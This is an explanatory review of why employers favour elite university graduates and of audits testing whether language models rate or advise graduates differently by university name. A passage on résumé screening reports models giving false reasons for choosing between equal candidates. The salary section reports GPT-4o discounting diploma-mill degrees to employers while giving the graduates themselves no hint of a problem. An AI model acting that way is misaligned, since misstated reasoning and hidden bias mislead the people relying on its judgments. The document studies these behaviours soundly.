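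If employers knew only the name, they would at first underpay graduates who were abler than their classmates, and pay would become more closely tied to AFQT scores as employers learned who was abler. The flat pattern among college graduates suggests that employers also use grades, majors, interviews and other information about the individual. But the estimate isn't precise enough to settle this, because the 95 percent confidence interval for the change over ten years runs from a fall of about 8 percentage points to a rise of about 11.

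If Arcidiacono and colleagues are right, *g* is already high when a graduate applies for a first job, and the name should add little to a full application. The name should matter most when the employer has seen only a short résumé, as in callback experiments.

### When the beliefs are wrong

So far, we have assumed that the employer knows the true average of each group. Aigner and Cain defend this assumption by appealing to competition. An employer who wrongly believes that one group is better will overpay its members and lose business to rivals who judge more accurately, unless all the rivals make the same mistake.

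*Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination* (Bohren, Haggag and colleagues, 2019) argues that economists have too readily assumed that people's beliefs about groups are accurate. Of the discrimination papers it reviewed from ten journals between 1990 and 2018, fewer than 7 percent allowed for mistaken beliefs in their analysis. A callback experiment can't distinguish a mistaken belief from an accurate one, or either from plain dislike of a group, because all three can produce the same gap in callbacks.

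An experiment by Bohren and colleagues shows how easily researchers can mistake false beliefs for dislike. They paid some people to answer a set of questions, and asked others, acting as employers, how much they would pay to hire each of twenty of these workers. The employers saw each worker's country, gender and age, along with details such as favorite drinks, but not how well the worker had done. They offered less to Americans than to Indians, although the two groups had done equally well. A researcher who assumed that the employers' beliefs were accurate would have concluded that they disliked Americans. But when asked what they expected, the employers said they thought the Americans had done much worse. After learning the true averages, the employers changed their offers in the direction that corrected the mistake.

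The same could be true of universities. Suppose graduates of the ordinary university average 58, but employers believe they average 50. With *g* at 0.5, the name effect is 5 points when it should be 1. Better information about the individual would shrink the effect whether or not the belief was accurate, so the shrinkage can't show whether employers are mistaken. Telling employers the true averages, as Bohren and colleagues did, would show this.

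Competition corrects such mistakes only if employers find out about them. Bohren and colleagues point out that employers often get little feedback on their decisions, and Spence noted that an employer whose beliefs drive a group out of the market gets no evidence that could change those beliefs. An employer who overrates Harvard will hire its graduates and may discover the mistake, but one who underrates Bridgewater State will rarely hire anyone from there and so has little chance to discover it. Employers are therefore probably more likely to go on underrating ordinary universities than overrating famous ones.

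### What attending an elite university adds

Employers may also prefer Harvard graduates because they think Harvard taught those graduates more, which economists call the human capital explanation. It competes with signalling, in which a credential can be valuable even if the education taught nothing. But it is compatible with statistical discrimination, which can occur whether teaching or selection made the group averages differ. A callback experiment can't separate teaching from selection, because it varies the university's name and doesn't observe anyone's skills. *Human Capital vs. Signaling is Empirically Unresolvable* (Huntington-Klein, 2018) argues more broadly that empirical work can't settle the question.

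Stacy Dale and Alan Krueger (2002), in *Estimating the Payoff to Attending a More Selective College*, estimated how much attending an elite university adds to a person's earnings after accounting for who gets in. They compared students who had been accepted and rejected by similar colleges but chose colleges of different selectivity. They reasoned that applications and admission decisions reflect ambition and talent that test scores miss. On average, students who attended the more selective college later earned about the same as those who had gone elsewhere, although students from low-income families did benefit.

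If employers paid much more for a famous name throughout people's careers, the students who had one should have earned more. But Dale and Krueger mainly studied people who started college in 1976, and measured their earnings in 1995. By then, employers had been able to observe their work for many years, so any effect of the name on their first job could have faded. The comparison is also somewhat doubtful, because students who turn down a more selective college are unusual and may have had good reasons, such as a better program in their field.

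Chetty and colleagues avoided that problem by studying waiting lists, and they too found that attending an Ivy-Plus college had little effect on average earnings. But attendance raised a student's chance of reaching the top 1 percent of earners, nearly doubled the chance of going to an elite graduate school, and almost tripled the chance of working at a prestigious firm.

This pattern is easier to explain if the university's name helps graduates get hired by a small number of employers than if its teaching makes them generally more productive, because higher productivity ought to raise average earnings too. It isn't conclusive, because the students might also have gained useful contacts or become more interested in finance and consulting careers. But it is a reason to look at how prestigious firms choose whom to hire.

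### Shared culture and status

For *Hiring as Cultural Matching* (2012), Lauren Rivera interviewed 120 employers at elite American investment banks, law firms and consulting firms, and observed a hiring committee. The firms typically used national prestige rankings to choose the few campuses where they recruited. The university's name therefore affected who got into a firm, but not their starting salary.

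Choosing campuses this way could be ordinary statistical discrimination. A ranking is an easy way to filter applicants, and a firm with far more applicants than places loses little by overlooking a few good ones. The interviews are harder to explain this way. The interviewers were bankers, lawyers and consultants with little training in interviewing, who might later work closely with the people they chose. Rivera found that they looked for candidates whose hobbies, experiences and manner resembled their own, and that this often outweighed concerns about how productive a candidate would be.

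An elite degree alone did not get a candidate through résumé screening. *Ivies, Extracurriculars, and Exclusion* (Rivera, 2011) describes a second screening, in which firms judged candidates by the prestige and intensity of their extracurricular activities. Rivera reports that employers still used educational credentials more often than any other criterion to solicit and screen résumés.

This evidence comes from interviews and observation in an unusual part of the labor market. Rivera chose it partly because the candidates' qualifications were so similar, which means culture can matter more. The interviews also can't show how much a university's name would matter if everything else about a candidate stayed the same.

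Rivera and András Tilcsik sent fictitious résumés to 316 employers offering summer positions at large law firms, keeping the academic record the same and varying signs of social class. According to a summary by The Society Pages, a sociology website, some applicants were named Cabot and listed sailing and classical music, while others were named Clark and listed track and field and country music. Men with the upper-class markers were significantly more likely to get a callback than women with them. In follow-up research, the pair found that employers saw upper-class applicants of both sexes as a better fit, but doubted whether the women were committed to a demanding career.

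Because the credentials were identical, the experiment shows that class can affect callbacks independently of education. This makes it plausible that employers favor elite universities because the name also suggests a wealthy background, though the experiment doesn't show that they do.

Better evidence of an applicant's skill should reduce the name effect under statistical discrimination, but not if employers value a shared background for its own sake. In that case, better evidence about the applicant's background might reduce it. For example, an interviewer may stop caring that an applicant went to a public college after learning that they row and spend the summer sailing. Evidence of skill also wouldn't reduce the effect at a consulting firm that wants famous university names on its staff list to impress clients. The firm would still want those names however much it knew about each person's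 work.

### Expecting a refusal

Employers may also hesitate to call an elite graduate who seems likely to turn them down. Some of the low-paying employers in the experiment by Deming and colleagues probably hesitated for this reason. This complicates the prediction that better information shrinks the name effect.

Suppose that, of the two applicants who scored 70, the elite graduate has a 60 percent chance of accepting an offer and the other graduate has a 64 percent chance. When *g* is 0.5, multiplying each chance by the estimated skill gives 39 for the elite graduate and 38.4 for the other, so the employer slightly prefers the elite graduate. When *g* is 0.9, the figures are 41.4 and 43.5, so the employer prefers the other graduate. Better information removes most of the gap in estimated skill but doesn't change either graduate's chance of accepting.

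An employer expects an elite graduate to turn down an offer largely because other employers also want that graduate. This explanation therefore depends on at least one of the other explanations being true for some employers in the market.

### What each explanation requires

Some of these explanations require much stronger assumptions than others, which matters when deciding whether any of them could also apply to a language model.

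- A decision with a payoff: Signalling and statistical discrimination both assume that employers gain from judging applicants well and lose from judging them badly. Expected refusal matters only if pursuing an applicant is costly. In cultural matching, the payoff may be a more congenial colleague instead of a more productive one.
- Uncertainty about the person: An employer who knew exactly how well an applicant would work would have no use for a signal or a group average, but might still want someone from a similar background or with a prestigious degree.
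- Beliefs about graduates: Signalling and the human capital explanation require the employer to believe that graduates of different universities differ in productivity. Statistical discrimination needs either that belief or more reliable information about one university's graduates than about another's. A belief that graduates differ can be mistaken and still produce a name effect.
- Applicants who respond: Signalling needs people who decide whether to pursue a credential by comparing its cost with what employers will pay for it. Expected refusal needs applicants who can turn an offer down. Statistical discrimination needs neither.
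- Feedback from outcomes: Employers need to see how the people they hire perform in order to learn about individuals, and in Spence's model this is also what keeps their beliefs about the credential in line with the facts. Accurate statistical discrimination needs either such feedback or some other source of correct averages. Mistaken beliefs last longest where feedback is missing.

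## Do models rate candidates from elite universities more highly?

Language models seem to rate candidates from the most famous universities slightly more highly. In the clearest evidence, four small or older models scored candidates from MIT about 0.3 points out of 10 higher than otherwise identical candidates from the University of Guayaquil in Ecuador. Larger and newer models may behave differently, and the audits that include them don't isolate the effect of the university's name.

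### The Ivy League against three other kinds of college

In *Evaluating Bias in LLMs for Job-Resume Matching*, Iso, Pezeshkpour and colleagues (2025) audited twelve models from 2023 and 2024. They took 400 pairs of real job descriptions and résumés, ten for each of 40 occupations, and changed the candidates' names and colleges to make 32,000 versions. Each model rated every candidate's fit for the job from 1 to 10. The colleges included Ivy League universities, historically Black colleges and universities (HBCUs) such as Howard, women's colleges such as Wellesley, and lesser-known colleges such as Eastern Michigan University.

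Iso and colleagues conclude that recent models have largely stopped responding to gender and race but are still biased about education. Yet in their results for GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o, two of the strongest models they tested, the candidate's college had almost no effect. Both findings can be true because they use different measures.

The claim that bias persists is based on a count of occupations. The researchers estimated how many points each kind of college added to a candidate's rating, using a regression that sets weak effects to exactly zero. They treated any remaining effect as a sign of bias. For Llama 3.1, effects of education remained in 40 percent of occupations, up from 20 percent for the previous version. This count measures how widespread the effects were, but not how large they were or whether they favored Harvard or Howard.

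The near-zero figures are effect sizes averaged over groups of occupations. Iso and colleagues report six for each model, three comparing women's colleges with the Ivy League and three comparing HBCUs with it. Five of the six are zero for both GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o. The sixth favors the Ivy League by 0.008 points for GPT-4-turbo and women's colleges by 0.010 points for GPT-4o. Even for Llama 3.1, no average is larger than 0.035 points, and the HBCU averages are either zero or slightly in the HBCUs' favor. Averaging can hide effects that differ in direction between occupations, and this type of regression also shrinks the effects it keeps. But a hidden preference for the Ivy League would have to be small or limited to a few occupations.

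Some older models show much larger average differences. The first Llama model, for example, favored HBCUs by an average of 0.46 points. But it was barely better than chance at telling suitable résumés from unsuitable ones, so its ratings are weak evidence of how a useful model would treat a college.

The most useful comparison here would be between the Ivy League and the lesser-known colleges. Iso and colleagues included those colleges in the audit but report no effect size for them. Wellesley and Smith are also selective and well known, so a model could rate their graduates as highly as Harvard's and still rate Eastern Michigan's lower.

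The HBCU comparison is also hard to interpret, because the name of an HBCU suggests the candidate's race. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) added membership of a college's alumni network to anonymized résumés. The college was either Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black, or Georgetown or Emory, which the researchers considered broadly comparable in academic standing. This one line biased the models' decisions. The bias shrank when the researchers suppressed patterns in the models' internal activity that correspond to race, so at least part of it came from race and not from prestige. Where they found racial bias, it favored Black candidates. If the models that Iso and colleagues tested had the same bias, it could have offset a preference for the Ivy League.

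### MIT and everywhere else

Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache (2026) provide more direct evidence in *Institutional Prestige as Geographic Bias in Large Language Models*. They asked four models (Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B) to score candidates from 0 to 10 in 30 scenarios. Six scenarios concerned hiring a research scientist, and the others concerned scholarships, business loans, health research grants and development projects. They varied the candidates' names and universities but kept their other credentials the same.

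In the first experiment, the average score was 7.76 for MIT, 7.57 for the University of Chile, 7.58 for the National University of Colombia and 7.46 for Guayaquil. The gap between MIT and Guayaquil was 0.297 points (95 percent confidence interval 0.175 to 0.422). All four models scored MIT higher than Guayaquil, by amounts ranging from 0.22 points for GPT-4o-mini to 0.37 for Gemini. If the models gave whole-number scores, a gap of 0.3 could mean that the name MIT raised the score by one point in three of ten cases and made no difference in the rest.

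This gap could reflect the country as well as the university, since MIT was the only one of the four in the United States. A second experiment therefore varied prestige and country separately by adding a prestigious university in Mexico, the National Autonomous University of Mexico (UNAM), and a less prestigious one in the United States, Framingham State University in Massachusetts.

| Average score out of 10 | United States | Latin America |
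|---|---|---|
| More prestigious | MIT: 7.76 | UNAM: 7.53 |
| Less prestigious | Framingham State: 7.47 | Guayaquil: 7.45 |

Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache averaged the differences between the two rows to get a prestige effect of 0.185 points, and the differences between the columns to get a country effect of 0.126 points. Chance would not easily produce effects this large, and the researchers conclude that prestige matters about one and a half times as much as country.

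The data don't establish that prestige matters more than country. The researchers treat UNAM against Framingham State as the critical test, because a model that responded only to prestige would rate UNAM higher and a model that responded only to country would rate Framingham higher. UNAM scored 0.058 points higher, but the confidence interval runs from −0.072 to 0.186, so either university could be ahead. This difference equals the prestige effect minus the country effect, so the comparison between those effects is inconclusive too. In the hiring scenarios alone, the country effect was slightly larger, at 0.187 points against 0.160 for prestige.

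A simpler reading of the table is that the models scored MIT higher than everywhere else. MIT beat Framingham State by 0.29 points, while UNAM beat Guayaquil by only 0.08. Judging by the width of the reported intervals, the difference between those gaps is a little over two standard errors, so it is probably real. The MIT comparison is also the most useful one here because both universities are in Massachusetts, so country can't explain the gap. But MIT is a single university with an unusual reputation for science, and many of the scenarios involved research. Harvard might score lower in those scenarios, as might MIT if the job were in publishing.

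The country effect may not carry over to larger models either. In *Need or Reputation?*, AlDahoul, Abdul Karim and Tan (2026) told models to act as a professor who could share an article, a dataset or a CV with only one of two people. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 tended to choose the person from the Global South, while two small models, including Llama 3.1 8B, tended to choose the one from the Global North. Sharing an article is very different from hiring someone, and the researchers varied academic rank and country but not the university. Still, small models may be a poor guide to how large ones treat a foreign university.

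### The journal mattered more than the university

In their third experiment, Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache varied both the candidate's university and the journal the candidate had published in, which was either *Nature* or *Neutrosophic Computing and Machine Learning*, a little-known open-access title. Publishing in *Nature* raised the average score by 1.94 points, 5.7 times the 0.34-point gain from having studied at MIT rather than Guayaquil.

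Leyva-Vázquez is editor-in-chief of the little-known journal, which also published an earlier version of the research in Spanish, and Smarandache edits a sister title. They disclose both positions and argue that they had no promotional motive because the result reflects badly on the journal. That argument is reasonable, but the ratio of 5.7 depends heavily on the journals they chose. *Nature* is among the most famous journals in the world, and a comparison with a respectable specialist journal would presumably have produced a much smaller effect. The little-known journal's title also names a narrow branch of logic, so a model may have rated the candidate lower partly because the work seemed irrelevant to a health grant or a development project.

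Rewarding the journal can also be more justified than rewarding the university, because editors and reviewers at *Nature* selected the person's own work, whereas MIT once selected the person. The large journal effect shows that these models respond strongly to a famous name attached to an achievement, but it isn't clear how much of that response is a mistake.

The university mattered less when the publication was impressive. MIT candidates led Guayaquil candidates by 0.53 points when both had published in the obscure journal, but by only 0.15 points when both had published in *Nature*. The university's name may add less when there is already strong evidence about the individual. Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache also suggest a ceiling effect, since MIT candidates with a *Nature* paper already scored close to 8 and the models rarely gave much higher scores. The experiment can't separate these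 explanations, because *Nature* made the evidence more favorable as well as more convincing.

### How often does a credential change the decision?

A difference of 0.3 points matters only if it changes who gets an interview. Basu and Chakraborty (2026) measured decisions directly in *When Names Change Verdicts*. They gave eleven models short descriptions of cases in ten fields, including hiring, lending and criminal justice. Each description had two versions that differed in something the researchers considered irrelevant, such as a person's name or the source of a credential. The models chose between fixed options, such as whether or not to recommend a candidate for interview. They were much newer than the models in the earlier audits and included GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6.

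In hiring, swapping the credential changed the decision in 10.9 percent of pairs (95 percent confidence interval: 6.4 to 18.1 percent). Some decisions would have changed anyway, because models are slightly random and sensitive to small edits. To estimate how many, Basu and Chakraborty made trivial changes to other descriptions, such as altering the punctuation or replacing a word with a synonym, and about 5 percent of decisions changed. The credential itself therefore seems to have changed the decision in about 6 percent of pairs.

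The noise estimate combines all ten fields, and only 30 of its 300 pairs came from hiring. But another comparison within hiring supports the result. Swapping names and other demographic details changed only 2.7 percent of decisions, so the hiring cases weren't unusually unstable.

Basu and Chakraborty don't state how many of the hiring swaps concerned universities. Their example replaces MIT with "State University", but the same category covers expert qualifications and other institutional affiliations, so the 10.9 percent is a flip rate for credentials in general. Without the net gap, readers also can't tell how much the models favored the more prestigious credential.

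The sample is small too. Each model judged only ten pairs for each combination of field and swap, or about 110 pairs across the eleven models, and the 10.9 percent corresponds to 12 flips. If every model saw the same ten pairs, one badly balanced description could account for as many as 11 of those flips. One flip in hiring moves a single model's rate by ten percentage points, so the audit can't show which models are most sensitive to credentials in hiring.

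Each model judged about 100 credential swaps across all ten fields, enough to detect large differences. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its decision in 10 percent of them, Mistral-Small in 9 percent, GPT-5.2 in 6 percent, Claude Opus 4.6 in 2 percent and GPT-OSS-120B in 1 percent. The intervals are wide, roughly 5 to 17 percent for Sonnet and 1 to 7 percent for Opus. These rates also include investment recommendations, where the swaps replaced one analyst with another and changed more than a fifth of decisions, so a model's overall rate may be a poor measure of how it treats graduates.

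Basu and Chakraborty also used a separate language model to compare the reasons given for each pair of decisions. In 24 percent of the flips caused by credentials, the explanations agreed although the decisions differed, which suggests that the flip was accidental. More extensive rewording can cause many more accidental flips. *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (2026) reports that, in an audit of 102 invented candidates, rewriting a résumé without changing the candidate's competence reversed a large fraction of decisions, even for the models that judged competence best. A better-written résumé may therefore help a borderline candidate as much as a better-known university.

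### Taking the decision away from the model

Basu and Chakraborty propose a remedy in which the model extracts facts and a fixed rule makes the decision. For a job application, the model fills in a short form with the candidate's years of experience, skills, education and fit with the role. A simple program then turns the entries into points. In the version for loans, good credit earns two points, and stable employment and low debt earn one each. The program approves any application with at least two points.

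With this arrangement, no swap of any kind changed a hiring decision, and the confidence interval for the flip rate has an upper limit of only 1.1 percent. Across all ten fields, the flip rate fell for seven of the nine models tested this way. It stayed the same for Claude Opus 4.6, which had rarely changed its decisions before, and rose from 3.7 to 6.2 percent for GPT-5.2. Basu and Chakraborty think that GPT-5.2 filled in the form inconsistently.

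The remedy works only if the model's entries on the form don't reflect a university's prestige. If a model enters "excellent" under education for an MIT graduate and "good" for a graduate of a state university, the program will apply the rule correctly and still favor MIT. Something like this may have happened with college admissions. Swapping credentials changed 0.9 percent of decisions when models decided for themselves who should get in, but 12.2 percent with the form and the rule. The two figures come from different numbers of models and cases, so they aren't strictly comparable, but the increase is too large to ignore.

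A flip rate of zero also doesn't mean that the rule chooses good candidates, since a program that rejected everyone would have a flip rate of zero too. A rule with a few broad categories will ignore many small differences between candidates, including some that matter. But an employer can read the rule and see exactly how many points a degree is worth.

### Degrees, skills and experience

A model can favor famous universities without giving much weight to education in general. Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring*, tested how Gemini 2.0 Flash weighs the parts of a freelancer's profile. They created 10,800 profiles of software developers in France, based on a real freelance marketplace, and paired each with 16 project descriptions. For each of the 172,800 pairs, the model scored the freelancer's chance of being hired from 0 to 10.

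Because the profiles included every combination of the features, the researchers could estimate the effect of each feature separately. Having a bachelor's degree instead of a master's lowered the score by only 0.06 points, while having less experience than the project required lowered it by 2.25. Having no track record on the platform lowered it by 1.2 points, and having a distantly related skill instead of the required one lowered it by 0.7.

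Hoffmann and colleagues varied the level of the degree, not the prestige of the university, so their result doesn't contradict the advantage for MIT. Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache tested the same model, Gemini, and it scored MIT candidates 0.28 points above those from Framingham State. If the two results are comparable, the name of the university changed Gemini's scores more than four times as much as the difference between a bachelor's and a master's degree. But the tasks were very different. A client hiring a freelance programmer can see past projects, ratings and prices, and has little need to know the programmer's education, whereas someone hiring a research scientist has good reason to care about it.

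The effect of education also depended on how the researchers framed the task. When they asked Gemini to rank three profiles, education and the prestige of former employers gained weight relative to other features. The researchers suggest that a feature with little effect on a score can still separate candidates who are otherwise alike. This matters for university names because recruiters often want a shortlist rather than a set of scores. A gap of 0.3 points could decide many places on a shortlist if the best candidates have nearly the same score.

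However, ranking adds another source of error, the order in which candidates are listed. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026) reports that in tests of five models, a candidate's position in the list had a larger effect than any demographic feature. If an audit always listed the Harvard graduate first, a preference for the first candidate could look like a preference for Harvard.

### Can the models recognize a better candidate?

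A university's name can influence a model more when the model can't tell good candidates from bad ones. Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested this ability in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, using pairs of résumés in which one candidate was clearly better qualified. They used language models to write résumés that met the requirements of real job advertisements, then added or removed one to three relevant qualifications. Nine models compared the résumés and could choose either candidate or neither.

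When the candidates differed by three qualifications, most of the models chose the better one at least 95 percent of the time. When they differed by only one, Claude Sonnet 4 was right in 87 or 93 percent of cases, depending on which model had written the résumés, GPT-5 in 83 or 90 percent, and GPT-4o-mini in only 50 or 59 percent. Most of these errors were refusals to choose, and models other than Llama 3.1 8B seldom chose the weaker candidate. On real résumés from an online forum, accuracy fell by about nine percentage points on average.

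Castleman and colleagues also made pairs of equally qualified candidates who differed only in wording and in signs of race or gender. For software jobs, GPT-5 correctly declined to choose in 98 percent of these pairs, GPT-4o-mini in 72 percent and Llama 3.1 8B in 18 percent. When models did choose, they sometimes gave false reasons, such as that one résumé was better formatted when the two had much the same format.

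The university didn't vary in any of these pairs, so they can't show whether a model would break a tie in favor of Harvard. But the 0.297-point gap between MIT and Guayaquil comes from four models, including GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 8B. Models that notice small differences in qualifications and recognize ties might rely less on the university's name. They might also know more about universities and rely on the name more, and no result here rules that out.

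The answer format also affects how well a model tracks qualifications. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, gave four models 210 résumés for 14 jobs and asked for judgments in six formats. Numerical scores generally reflected changes in qualifications better than pass-or-fail decisions did, and comparisons between two candidates depended on which came first. A pass-or-fail audit can therefore miss a modest name effect that scores would show, as happened with GPT-4.1's yes-or-no decisions in Facchini's audit.

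### Current frontier models

No large audit of the strongest models available in late 2026 seems to have varied the university. Facchini's retest in September 2026 still found a preference for elite universities, but it covered only one model and one imaginary start-up. Basu and Chakraborty tested several leading models of early 2026, but they mixed universities with other credentials. In an audit published in November 2026, Roy and colleagues treated names and the order of the candidates, not universities, as the irrelevant cues.

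We can't guess confidently from the older results, because the effect could have disappeared in some models but not others. In the audit by Basu and Chakraborty, Claude Opus 4.6 was much less sensitive to credentials than Claude Sonnet 4.5, but GPT-5.2 was no less sensitive than the older Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Researchers could fill this gap by adapting the audit of race by Gao and colleagues to change the school instead of the personal name. With as many pairs per model as that audit, and flip rates like those in the existing audits, they could clearly distinguish a net preference of one percentage point for the elite university from chance.

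## Does a university's name change the advice a user receives?

In 2024, naming Harvard in a prompt raised the opening salary that ChatGPT recommended by about $7,000. The increase was roughly the same whether the graduate or a hiring manager asked. Nobody seems to have published a replication on models from 2025 or 2026. The evidence on advice about where to study is weaker, because researchers have varied the student rather than the university.

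### What a name was worth

The salary figures come from the audit by Geiger and colleagues, who tested 49 university names and a control prompt that named none. The names belonged to 41 real American universities, four invented ones and four "diploma mills", which the authorities had closed as fraudulent. The audit also varied the degree subject (19 versions), the graduate's pronouns (four) and who was asking (two), which produced 7,600 prompts. In June 2024, the researchers sent each prompt 13 times to each of four versions of ChatGPT, making 395,200 queries.

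For each version, the researchers used a regression to estimate how many dollars each name added to the recommendation, compared with naming no university.

| University | GPT-3.5 (June 2023) | GPT-3.5 (January 2024) | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4o | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard | $8,090 | $7,475 | $7,636 | $5,198 | $7,100 |
| MIT | $6,773 | $7,157 | $4,957 | $5,669 | $6,139 |
| Stanford | $6,907 | $6,179 | $6,196 | $4,540 | $5,955 |
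| Princeton | $5,887 | $5,240 | $4,241 | $4,341 | $4,927 |
| Berkeley | $2,334 | $2,578 | $1,917 | $602 | $1,858 |
| Hogwarts (fictional) | $903 | $2,502 | −$6 | $2,191 | $1,397 |
| Cambridge State (diploma mill) | $1,514 | $1,384 | $843 | −$537 | $801 |
| Eastern Michigan | −$2,692 | −$1,374 | −$1,898 | −$816 | −$1,695 |
| University of Phoenix (online) | −$5,651 | −$3,968 | −$3,106 | −$5,135 | −$4,465 |

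The Harvard premium was about 4 to 8 percent of the average recommendation, depending on the version. Because the models usually answered in multiples of $5,000, the smaller average premiums mostly reflect how often a name changed the answer by $5,000. For example, Berkeley's average of $1,858 would result if its name added $5,000 to a little over a third of answers and nothing to the rest.

Harvard, MIT, Stanford and Princeton had much larger premiums than the other universities. Below them, *U.S. News & World Report* rank predicts a university's premium poorly. UCLA has the same rank as Berkeley but gained only $213. The University of California, San Diego, ranked 28th, lost $819, more than the University of Alabama lost at 170th. The University of Washington, ranked 40th, gained slightly more than Northwestern, ranked 9th. The job was at Google, so some of these differences may reflect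 universities' links with technology companies.

On average across the four versions, 32 of the 49 university names lowered the recommended figure. Eastern Michigan was one of them, so a graduate who left it out of the prompt would have been told to ask for slightly more.

The university affected the recommended salary less than the field of study did. Computer science graduates were advised to ask for about $18,500 more than history graduates, while the gap between Harvard and University of Phoenix graduates was about $11,600. Switching the pronouns changed the recommendation by only about $1,060 on average.

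The version of ChatGPT mattered most. Geiger and colleagues found that GPT-4o recommended that University of Phoenix graduates open salary negotiations at about $133,000, while the newer version of GPT-3.5 recommended about $114,000 for Harvard graduates. At the time, ChatGPT moved free users from GPT-4o to that version of GPT-3.5 once they used up their quota, so the same person could have received both kinds of advice in one afternoon.

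### Hogwarts and the diploma mills

Hogwarts, the wizard school in the Harry Potter books, gained more on average than Northwestern. This premium might come from the name's fame, or the models might have treated the prompt as a joke and given higher figures. The premium was over $2,000 in GPT-4o and the newer GPT-3.5, but almost zero in GPT-4 Turbo.

Invented names that sounded like ordinary colleges did worse. The invented Southeastern Midland State University lost $1,400 on average, about the same as the real University of Massachusetts Boston, which lost $1,336. If a university's nonexistence had strongly affected the models' advice, the invented one should have lost much more.

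Louisiana closed Cambridge State University as a diploma mill in 1998. Geiger and colleagues suggest that it did well because the models, like many people, confused it with the University of Cambridge in England. The other three diploma mills, Rochville, Belford and Almeda, lost between about $200 and $1,700 in the three older versions and between about $3,600 and $4,500 in GPT-4o. GPT-4o seems to have had more information about them, but Cambridge State still lost only $537 in that version.

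The three newer versions almost never refused to name a salary, even for a Hogwarts graduate. The prompt told them to reply with only the figure and not to explain it, which left little room for objections. In an ordinary conversation, the same models' replies might have mentioned that Hogwarts is fictional.

Results also varied between versions for real universities that serve minority students. North Carolina A&T, a historically Black university, had a $3,356 penalty in the oldest version but an $808 premium in GPT-4 Turbo. The elite premium was much more stable. It was at least $4,200 for each of the top four universities in all four versions.

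### Higher pay or bolder bargaining?

A model could recommend a higher salary figure to a Harvard graduate because it predicts that employers pay Harvard graduates more, or because it predicts the same final salary but advises the Harvard graduate to bargain more boldly. The premiums in the table can't distinguish these reasons because they average the answers given to graduates with those given to hiring managers. A $7,000 average premium could mean $7,000 for each, or $14,000 for the graduate and nothing for the manager.

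The models' recommendations depended on who was asking. GPT-4o recommended about $22,000 more to graduates than to hiring managers, which makes sense if each side expects to compromise. In the oldest version, the difference was only about $4,300.

An appendix to the earlier version of the paper by Geiger and colleagues gives separate averages for the graduate's and the manager's prompts, rounded to the nearest thousand dollars. In both versions of GPT-3.5, naming Harvard raised the graduate's request and the manager's offer by about $8,000 each. In GPT-4o, it raised the request by about $6,000 and the offer by about $4,000. In GPT-4 Turbo, it raised the request by about $8,000, and the combined estimate implies a similar increase in the offer.

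The simplest explanation is that the models associated Harvard with higher pay and used that association when advising both sides. If the name had only made the advice bolder, it would have raised the graduate's request but not the manager's offer. Bolder advice could still explain some of the graduate's premium, especially in GPT-4o. A better test would ask the model separately what salary the two sides will probably agree on and what the graduate should request first.

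When graduates asked for themselves, all four versions recommended about $1,000 more to those who gave their pronouns as he/him than to those who gave she/her. When a manager asked, Geiger and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between "he" and "she" in any version. The difference in wording may explain this, because a sentence stating one's pronouns is more conspicuous than an ordinary "he" or "she". Still, the results show that an effect on personal advice need not appear in selector advice, so the Harvard premiums could have differed between the two.

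The separate averages also change the result for the diploma mills. GPT-4o told hiring managers to offer a Rochville graduate about $107,000, which is $9,000 less than it recommended when the prompt named no university. It told Rochville graduates themselves to ask for about $137,000, the same amount it recommended to graduates who named no university. The results for Belford and Almeda followed the same pattern. GPT-4o therefore discounted these degrees when advising the employer, but gave the graduate no sign that the degree might be a problem.

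This could harm someone who had paid for a Rochville degree in good faith. The graduate's opening request would be $30,000 above the employer's opening offer, instead of the usual $21,000 or so, and the graduate wouldn't know why the gap was larger. We can't tell whether GPT-4o avoided questioning a user's own credentials or made less use of what it had learned about Rochville when the graduate was asking.

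### What newer negotiation audits tested

All four versions are more than two years old, and the experiment covered one job at one company. More recent audits of salary advice have used other models and jobs, but the two described here did not vary the university.

In *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias*, Sorokovikova, Chizhov and colleagues (2025) asked four models what salary a user should request for a junior or senior job in Denver. The user stated their sex, their ethnicity, or whether they were an expatriate, a migrant or a refugee. The difference in recommended salary was statistically significant in 111 of 400 comparisons between two such users. The researchers then combined the characteristics that had drawn the highest figures into one user and those that had drawn the lowest into another. The models recommended a significantly higher salary to the "male Asian expatriate" than to the "female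 Hispanic refugee" in 35 of 40 tests.

When Sorokovikova and colleagues told the models to take on the same identities and answer exam questions instead, only two of 720 comparisons remained significant after correcting for the number of tests. A personal detail can therefore have little measurable effect on a model's exam answers and still change the salary it recommends. The same could be true of a university's name.

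The researchers also point out that a chatbot with memory may already have stored these details. A user who once asked for help with a résumé might later get salary advice that depends on their university, even if the new question doesn't mention it.

Born, Curhan and Bowles (2026), in *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles*, tested newer models, including GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6. In their main experiment, they sent 80,000 prompts to four models, keeping the candidate's qualifications the same and signaling gender through first names and pronouns. All four recommended higher salaries for men. The gap was largest for Claude Sonnet 4.6, at $15,915, and smallest for Llama 3.3 70B, at $1,594.

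The Claude figure is more than twice the average Harvard premium from 2024, although the two aren't directly comparable because the jobs were different. It is a good reason not to assume that newer models ignore personal details when they recommend a salary, but it doesn't show whether they still respond to universities. Developers have a much stronger legal and public incentive to reduce differences by gender than by university, which many people consider a legitimate reason to pay someone more.

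Born and colleagues also asked the models to rank 25 things a candidate might negotiate. The models ranked remote work and parental leave higher for women, and stock options and relocation assistance higher for men. These differences closely matched the ratings of 500 American adults, who judged how strongly each item was associated with being a breadwinner or a caregiver.

A university's name might also influence advice about things other than salary. A model could recommend the same salary to two graduates but tell only the one from Stanford to ask for stock. Geiger and colleagues collected only salaries, so their audit would miss this difference.

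### Advice about where to study

Oxford may be the better choice for a student, so a model's recommendation to apply there isn't evidence of a name effect. The available studies change the description of the student and record what the model recommends. They can show which universities a model tends to suggest to which students, but not whether a university's name affects those suggestions.

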